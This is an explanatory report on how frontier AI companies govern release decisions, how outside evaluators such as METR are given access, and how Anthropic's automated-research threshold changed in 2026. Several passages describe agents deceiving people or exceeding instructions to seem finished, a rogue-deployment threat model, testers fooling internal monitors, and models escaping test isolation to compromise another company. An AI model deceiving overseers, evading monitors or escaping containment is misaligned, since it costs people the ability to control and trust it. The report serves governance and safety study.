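This rule was less automatic than it looked, because the same two people judged both whether the model was far enough below the threshold and whether the temporary measures were good enough. Anthropic also expected that withdrawal or deletion would "rarely be necessary". But if the two found the safeguards inadequate, the policy specified what they should do next.

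The current version replaces this rule with a judgment, explained in the Risk Report, about whether the benefits justify the risks. Even if Amodei and the officer found that a model had crossed a threshold and that its safeguards fell short of the standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, they could still release it if they thought the benefits were large enough.

Suppose Fenwick's filter misses a third of the requests for help attacking industrial controls. Under a rule like version 2.2, the company would have to fix the filter, block the whole subject or withhold the model. Under a rule like version 3.4, its chief executive could release the model and explain that its value to water engineers outweighs the danger. That explanation might be right, but an outsider would find it much harder than under version 2.2 to show that Fenwick had broken its policy.

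Anthropic still has some fixed obligations. It has committed to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025, so weakening them for a new model would depart from its published plan. The only explicit promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic can also hold a model back without being obliged to, as it did in November 2026. Amodei said the company's classifiers against misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay gives researchers six more weeks and that he may extend it in January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson's account mentions no clause of the RSP that required either step. The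 delay is good evidence that the present management will postpone a release for safety. It is weaker evidence about the policy, which would have allowed the release if Amodei and the officer had judged the risk acceptable.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, staff prepare reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then considers its advice and makes the final decision, as the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Under the April 2025 framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The RSP doesn't give Anthropic's Board an equivalent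 power in ordinary cases.

Advisers who meet to review a model depend on specialists who have spent weeks testing it. In August 2026 it was unclear who at OpenAI did this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

As written, OpenAI's rule is firmer than Anthropic's. The safeguards it requires at the High and Critical thresholds must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, so a release can't go ahead just because its benefits are large. But OpenAI's leadership, which the rule is supposed to restrain, still decides what counts as sufficient.

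The Astra case shows how quickly such decisions can arise. After expert assessments and only a few days of tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

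OpenAI therefore slowed down before its September determination, which made safeguards during development compulsory. Astra was one reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test and compromised another company's systems. It is hard to tell how much of the pause came from the framework and how much from the embarrassment of a real breach.

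OpenAI was preparing a new framework at the time, but its September announcement about Astra still referred to the existing one. The Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document from May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the law in California and the European Union. Even after publishing that document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach.

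Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. Before making a model generally available, the company must also write a safety case for each Critical Capability Level the model has reached, and the relevant committee must find it adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

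This is a real condition on release, and a committee may be able to resist a chief executive more easily than a single officer could. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase "appropriate corporate governance bodies" which committee will decide in a given case, or whether its members are also responsible for the product's success.

| Company and policy | Who drafts | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is informed |
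|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4, ordinary case | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody under the RSP | Board, Trust and at least 200 staff; the public gets a redacted report |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4, when a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the approval of the Board and the Trust | Board or Trust, by refusing approval | As above |
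| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Staff, for the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, on the group's advice | Board | The board's Safety and Security Committee; the public gets results for major models |
| Google DeepMind, framework as of February 2025 | Staff, who write response plans and safety cases | A corporate governance body | No separate body named | Governments, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |

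### Marginal risk arguments

At Anthropic, the Board and the Trust can veto a decision to go ahead when the case for it relies heavily on what other companies are doing. One example is a marginal risk argument, which holds that a release adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same threat.

Suppose four of Fenwick's rivals already sell models without a filter on attacks against industrial controls, which gives extortionists a 20% chance of breaking into some town's water plant this year. If Fenwick also releases its model without a filter, the chance rises to 21%, so it can truthfully claim to add only one percentage point. But each rival can make a similar claim, because the other four models would remain available if it withdrew its own. If all five companies used filters, the chance might be 2%. Together the companies have raised the risk by 19 points, but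 their five marginal risks add up to only 5, so none of them counts the other 14.

The argument also fits some threats better than others. A would-be attacker who can't get help from Claude can turn to another company's model, so a rival's careless release reduces what Anthropic's filters can achieve. The argument fits sabotage by a misaligned model inside Anthropic less well, because a careless rival adds a second source of danger without reducing the one at Anthropic.

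Anthropic allows itself to use marginal risk arguments under certain conditions. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and its case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, its published Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, and describe the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A separate rule requires the company to acknowledge when its own models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

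If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and either can refuse. Within the company's structure, they are best placed to judge whether others' bad behaviour is sufficient justification.

The trigger for this veto is weak because Anthropic has little need for a marginal risk argument when it rates the absolute risk as low. It gave that rating in August to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which it had rated "very low" in February. So the Board and the Trust gain their veto mainly when management has already concluded that the danger is high. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would presumably also judge whether the argument played a major role, and finding that it did would reduce the officer's own authority. Anthropic could fix this second problem by letting the Trust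 decide when its approval is necessary.

Meta built the comparison into its threshold instead. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios the company had described. A model no more useful to an attacker than one already on the market would therefore fall below the threshold, and nobody at Meta would have to argue for an exception on the grounds that it added little risk.

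### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promises to delay are in Appendix A of the RSP. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

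Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety case. The delay lasts until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall risk reduction. If a competitor adopts just one clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

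These promises do not cover what may be the most likely situation: several companies have highly capable models, and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would not be far enough ahead for its first promise to apply, and its promise to match the others would not bind it if one of them was careless. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

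The appendix became less hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met the automated research threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models. Whether the promises now apply depends largely on Anthropic's rivals, and evidence about them is hard to get. OpenAI itself recognised how capable Astra might be only after a few days of testing in August, so a competitor could hardly have had clear evidence in July.

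OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, allowing it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the new clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. The framework requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

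OpenAI's requirements are firm, though it can weaken them if other companies behave badly, while Anthropic has a flexible policy that can become stricter if others behave well. Earlier versions of the RSP were closer to OpenAI's approach, since Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent protections. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies did the same.

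The argument for these clauses starts with the concern about careless rivals that METR raised in 2023. AI safety is a collective-action problem because each company bears the burden of its own restraint, but the benefit depends on what the others do. A careful company that stops alone loses both the advanced models it needs for safety research and some of its influence over everyone else. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

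The objection is that such clauses let standards fall together. If one company drops a safeguard and a second lowers its own to just above that level, a third that had been matching the second can do the same. All three may end up close to the lowest standard without breaking their policies. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase ought to prevent this. But it requires calculating marginal risk, and in Fenwick's example, five companies could each find a small increase while together causing a large one.

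Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. They still think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of admitting that competition affects decisions, but a weaker one of letting the company itself decide when a competitor's conduct justifies a lower standard.

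How much these clauses matter depends on whether restraint by one company changes what the others do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it often does. He writes that other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in believing this, though the spread of responsible scaling policies lends his claim some support. He also accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real", and he wants legislation to control the pace of development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for collective action by AI companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

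OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down without waiting for a rival to do the same, so fear of competitors does not rule out a pause of several weeks. A delay of six months or a year would be a much better test of the collective-action argument, because a competitor would have time to train and release a stronger model.

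## What outside evaluators do and what they are allowed to see

No outside evaluator can veto a release at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An evaluator can report a dangerous result to the company, and sometimes to the public, but the company's executives or committees decide how to respond. Suppose Fenwick's staff got its model to break into six of the twenty water-plant networks, and an outside tester gets it to break into nine. Fenwick's chief executive can still launch the model on Monday, but if the tester has the right to publish, the chief executive makes that decision knowing that customers and regulators can read the result on Tuesday. An evaluator's influence therefore depends largely on what it can see and what it can publish.

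People use the term "outside evaluation" for four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | What the evaluator gets | What it produces | Can the result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Early access to the model and some information about it | Test results, which often appear in the system card | Only if the company chooses to wait |
| Reviewing a company's risk analysis | The written analysis, often in a fuller version than the public gets | A judgment on the evidence and reasoning | No; the models are usually in use already |
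| Assessing a company from the inside | Internal models, tools and records | A report on risks across the company's models and practices | No; the assessment is not tied to a release |
| Testing by a government institute | Early access to the model, usually by agreement with the company | Results for the company and the government, some of them public | Not through the test itself |

### Testing a model before release

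METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, the general version, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. METR's tasks included Sunlight, which asks a model to work out how to mimic sunlight, and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR also tested how well the model argues about conceptual questions.

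Open-ended tasks like these are useful for testing a strong model because it is less likely to reach the top score on them than on an exam with a fixed set of answers. But METR's assessments were preliminary and used too few tasks to show that a model lacks an ability.

Evaluators without early access have to test whatever the company sells. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused with Fable 5, an earlier model. When a prompt to Fable 5 set off a safety filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Evaluators who connected their own software to the model got a refusal instead. They could count the task as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try it, but either way the score no longer measured what Fable 5 could do. These evaluators also couldn't use the less restricted Mythos 5, because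 Anthropic had not released it publicly.

Government institutes can often test a model earlier. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, and *How good is Mythos?* analyses the results. The institute's narrower tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text. The exercises have four levels of difficulty, and models began scoring near the maximum on the easiest level long ago. The analysis compares Mythos Preview with the trend among earlier models on the harder levels, but with so few data points, it is hard to tell whether the trend has changed.

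A company has more reason to stay on good terms with a government institute than with a small non-profit. But the UK institute is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release. A government can forbid one only if its laws allow it.

### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have for the evaluation.

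With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to the model and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The company may also switch off its filters or provide a version without the training to refuse harmful requests. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see part of the model's inner workings and train the model further on data the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all of the model's internal calculations.

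The difference between black-box and grey-box access matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose Fenwick's model answers a certain request with a working attack command once in 10,000 tries. A black-box evaluator who makes the request 1,000 times has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing the command. A grey-box evaluator can see the probability the model gives to each successive piece of text. If they know which command to look for, they can multiply those probabilities to get the one-in-10,000 figure without waiting for the model to produce the command.

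Deeper access also helps evaluators find hidden abilities and backdoors that more questions may never uncover. Further training can bring out an ability that the model doesn't show when asked, and examining its internal calculations makes it easier to find a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

Companies have reasons to limit what evaluators see. An evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and other trade secrets, and notes on how to get past a filter would help an attacker who stole them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled connection.

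Information about a model can matter to an evaluator as much as access to it. An evaluator may want to know about the training data, the tools the released model will have, the company's own test results and its safeguards. At the low end of disclosure, the company only answers yes or no. For example, OpenAI gave METR an attestation, a formal assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The evaluator has to take the company's word for such an assurance. With full transcripts of the company's tests, an evaluator could check whether a low score came from a weak model or from weak elicitation.

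The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short test, evaluators can find obvious problems using methods they already have, but they can rarely build a new test or repeat one that went wrong. If the test runs longer, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

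The code also requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
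| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

On this reading of the code, a company can meet the "best practice" standard with the weakest of the three levels. The researchers expect the standards to change. They also warn that one kind of access can't replace another. An evaluator who has the full training data but can only query the model may still miss a backdoor, and a team with only a week may not have time to use all the documents it receives.

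### Assessing a company from the inside

Testing before release leaves out models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) announced plans to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the first result, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

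Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information such as how their staff used AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. Each company had to agree to take part, and a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped METR negotiate the agreements.

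METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

The evidence on motive came mostly from how agents behaved when a task was difficult. They routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. To assess ability, METR ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert weeks,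 but they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.

For the safeguards part of the assessment, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes and plans. Since the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

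No one could have learned this by testing a finished model from outside, so the report is good evidence that deep access is valuable. But some of METR's case for trusting written reasoning relied on the companies' own statements about how they trained their models. METR also gathered its evidence in February and March 2026 and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and the reassuring half of its conclusion was out of date by December.

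OpenAI later allowed a similar test. In October 2026, someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A test like this is useful even if the company keeps full control of its releases, because the company learns which vulnerabilities it needs to fix.

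### Reviewing a company's risk analysis

A reviewer of a risk analysis starts from what the company has written and judges whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, without the wider access that Anthropic began giving METR that month.

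Reviewers who see only the report can notice bad reasoning or missing evidence, but they can't check the facts. If the model managed nine break-ins but Fenwick's engineers overlooked three and reported six, these reviewers couldn't find the other three.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none altered its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but even a rarely used veto can affect the public record, because reviewers may soften their criticism in advance and readers can't tell how many reviews went unpublished.

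When METR prepared its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report, so METR could see exactly what the company was keeping from the public. In its March 2026 review of another sabotage report, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can see how much of a judgment they could check themselves.

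### The external-review clause in Anthropic's policy

The RSP requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself places above its automated research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide whether this is the case. Anthropic also expects employees who have read the full report to speak up if they think the public version omits too much.

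The reasoning behind the two conditions is sensible, because outside experts can review the important evidence without an invitation if all of it is public. But the first condition excludes many dangerous models. A model could greatly help people build biological weapons and still be unable to automate research. Anthropic could then redact its analysis of that model heavily without having to commission a review.

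The clause probably did not require a review of the August report, which came out before Anthropic's November disclosure that it had met the threshold. The clause could apply for the first time to the next report.

The Trust can ask for a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange it. The Trust can do this whatever the model's abilities and however much of the report is redacted, so this power covers much of what the other review requirements leave out. But the review may be private, in which case the public would not learn what the reviewer found.

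Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the Board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how those tests can give misleading results. They should also have reasons to be candid, which in Anthropic's view rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on working with it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at the company.

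Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust. It may divide the sections among several reviewers, but each section must go to at least one of them. It can withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and fear of leaks is not a good enough reason. Reviewers judge the evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and assess whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

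These terms are much better than those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether. A voluntary review doesn't have to meet the policy's standard for a mandatory one.

Anthropic asks, but does not require, reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving the report. If Anthropic takes the full week to send the report, a review could appear 37 days after the Board and the Trust receive it, when management has already made its decision. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it, though the clause probably did not cover those reviews.

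Anthropic would like reviewers to finish before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. That would be an improvement, because the Board and the Trust could raise a reviewer's objections with management while the models were still new. It would not give reviewers a veto, because the clause only requires Anthropic to complete a review, whatever the review concludes.

### What changed in October 2026

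In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to what employees have. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

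The METR team has six members. Anthropic gave them company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors, and encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

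Anthropic gave up its veto over publication (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). It can still require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

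METR set out its approach to risk assessment on October 14. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, under this approach, METR can disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers can then at least distinguish conclusions they can check from those they have to take on trust.

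The terms changed a good deal over the year:

| Engagement | What METR could see | What the company could do to the published result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Decide which non-public evidence to disclose; no editorial control |
| Misalignment review, October 20, 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
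| Team inside Anthropic, announced October 15, 2026 | Tools and information similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Redact material in set categories; no veto |

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

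Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because competitors would want the details of how a company speeds up its research. Heavy redaction is therefore likely to continue in this area, however good the terms are. The public then has to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the new arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to restrain Anthropic, and that any authority it has would last only as long as Anthropic allowed. Gyges wrote this in September, after Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors if it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic's arrangement with METR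 depends on the company's own promise.

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. The external-review clause in Anthropic's policy sets much the same standard for reviewers, but it does not exclude friends, former colleagues or people who share an office building. In a field this small, such ties may influence a reviewer just as much.

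METR's best answer is that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. An evaluator that Fenwick paid $500,000 a year would not have to lie to keep the contract, because it could settle enough of the close calls in Fenwick's favour. METR relies on donations and turns down those that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR therefore does not need Anthropic's money, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it evaluates.

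METR still needs AI companies' cooperation to publish this kind of work, and much of its reputation rests on having seen what others have not. Anthropic's rule excludes reviewers who depend "entirely" on such companies, but it allows a great deal of partial dependence. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, but disclosure doesn't change what it would lose if a company withdrew access.

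The shortage of evaluators makes this harder to solve. METR lists about two dozen technical staff, so a team of six at one company is about a quarter of that number, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also have internal models that need evaluating. If METR lost access to a company, few organisations could take over. A company could also look for a more lenient evaluator, and the public would have trouble telling whether it had switched for better expertise or an easier review.

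An evaluator that works for several competitors holds confidential information from each of them. To limit leaks, METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. Even so, attackers stole a key in March 2026 that gave them paid use of public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and it has since spent more on security. These incidents give companies a reasonable argument for caution about what they share, though a company could use the same argument to hide embarrassing findings.

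Common standards might make evaluators less dependent on what each company is willing to offer. AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to test whatever the evaluator is assessing. If several companies adopted it, evaluators could cite it when a company offered only three days with a filtered model, and they would spend less time negotiating. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR contributed to AEF-1 and another standard, STREAM, so the leading evaluator has helped write the rules for its own profession. That is common in young professions, but it is a reason to involve other evaluators too.

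METR's record suggests it is willing to criticise companies that give it access. It published its criticism of the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and it later thought it plausible that the models in the August report had crossed an early warning threshold. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so its criticism didn't imply that the company should withdraw a model. METR has not yet published a finding that a company's risk is unacceptable while an important launch is pending, which would be a much harder test of its independence and of the company's promise not to interfere.

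Even a fully independent evaluator may have little to verify. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

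Financial auditors can work from private records because they check them against public accounting rules. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules yet, so they must use their own judgment to assess evidence that the public often can't see. Cotra would like companies to publish more of that evidence. Researchers who have no special access to lose could then examine it too, and much less would depend on whether METR, or any other single evaluator, judged it correctly.

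## One threshold followed through 2026: AI that speeds up AI research

The dispute over whether Anthropic had reached its automated research threshold is unusually well documented. In February 2026 the company found that its best model had not crossed the threshold, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold. Between those dates, Anthropic changed the threshold's wording three times and METR reviewed the evidence twice.

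The threshold concerns AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company tests only for AI research, which matches its models' current strengths and is easier to assess.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

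Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic can meet the threshold through replacement or through acceleration.

Replacement means that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If Fenwick spent $100 million a year on its researchers, a model that could do all their work for $450 million would count.

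Acceleration means that AI capabilities as a whole are improving at twice the baseline rate, or that Anthropic expects them to. The baseline is the higher of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. This stops a company from using a slow year as its baseline, which would make a doubling easier to reach.

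Acceleration must meet two more conditions. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress will speed up even more if the trend continues. A company that doubled its pace by buying twice as many chips would not meet the threshold.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

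Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two ordinary years it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). A company progressing at twice the ordinary rate gets that 81-fold increase in one year.

Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose Fenwick's supply of chips still grows threefold a year, because AI researchers can't quickly build chip factories. To reach 81, its algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year (81 ÷ 3). That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so the algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as usual.

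Researchers have to speed up by more than algorithmic progress does, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

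In the same model, doubling productivity would raise the overall rate of progress to only about 1.2 times the ordinary rate. Twice the labour makes algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast, so Fenwick's algorithms would become about 4.7 times as efficient in a year instead of three times, and effective compute would grow about fourteenfold instead of ninefold.

Cotra also accounts for good ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and concludes that Anthropic's researchers might now need to be about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The two figures are strikingly close, but the match is weak support because the estimate assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and because people are poor judges of their own speed.

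Counting output doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thought this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain, because it measured the quantity of code, not its quality.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since.

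| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Lower level: AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: AI that can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 24, 2026) | Among other things, AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
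| 3.1 (April 2, 2026) | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in overall capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | As before, but AI that only stops progress from slowing down does not count |

Some readers took the ambiguous 3.0 wording to mean that AI had doubled the productivity of researchers. On Cotra's model, that would happen when overall progress was only about a fifth faster than usual. Version 3.1 ruled that reading out. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, and the company may well have meant the stricter condition all along. But for anyone who had relied on the other reading, the threshold was now much harder to cross.

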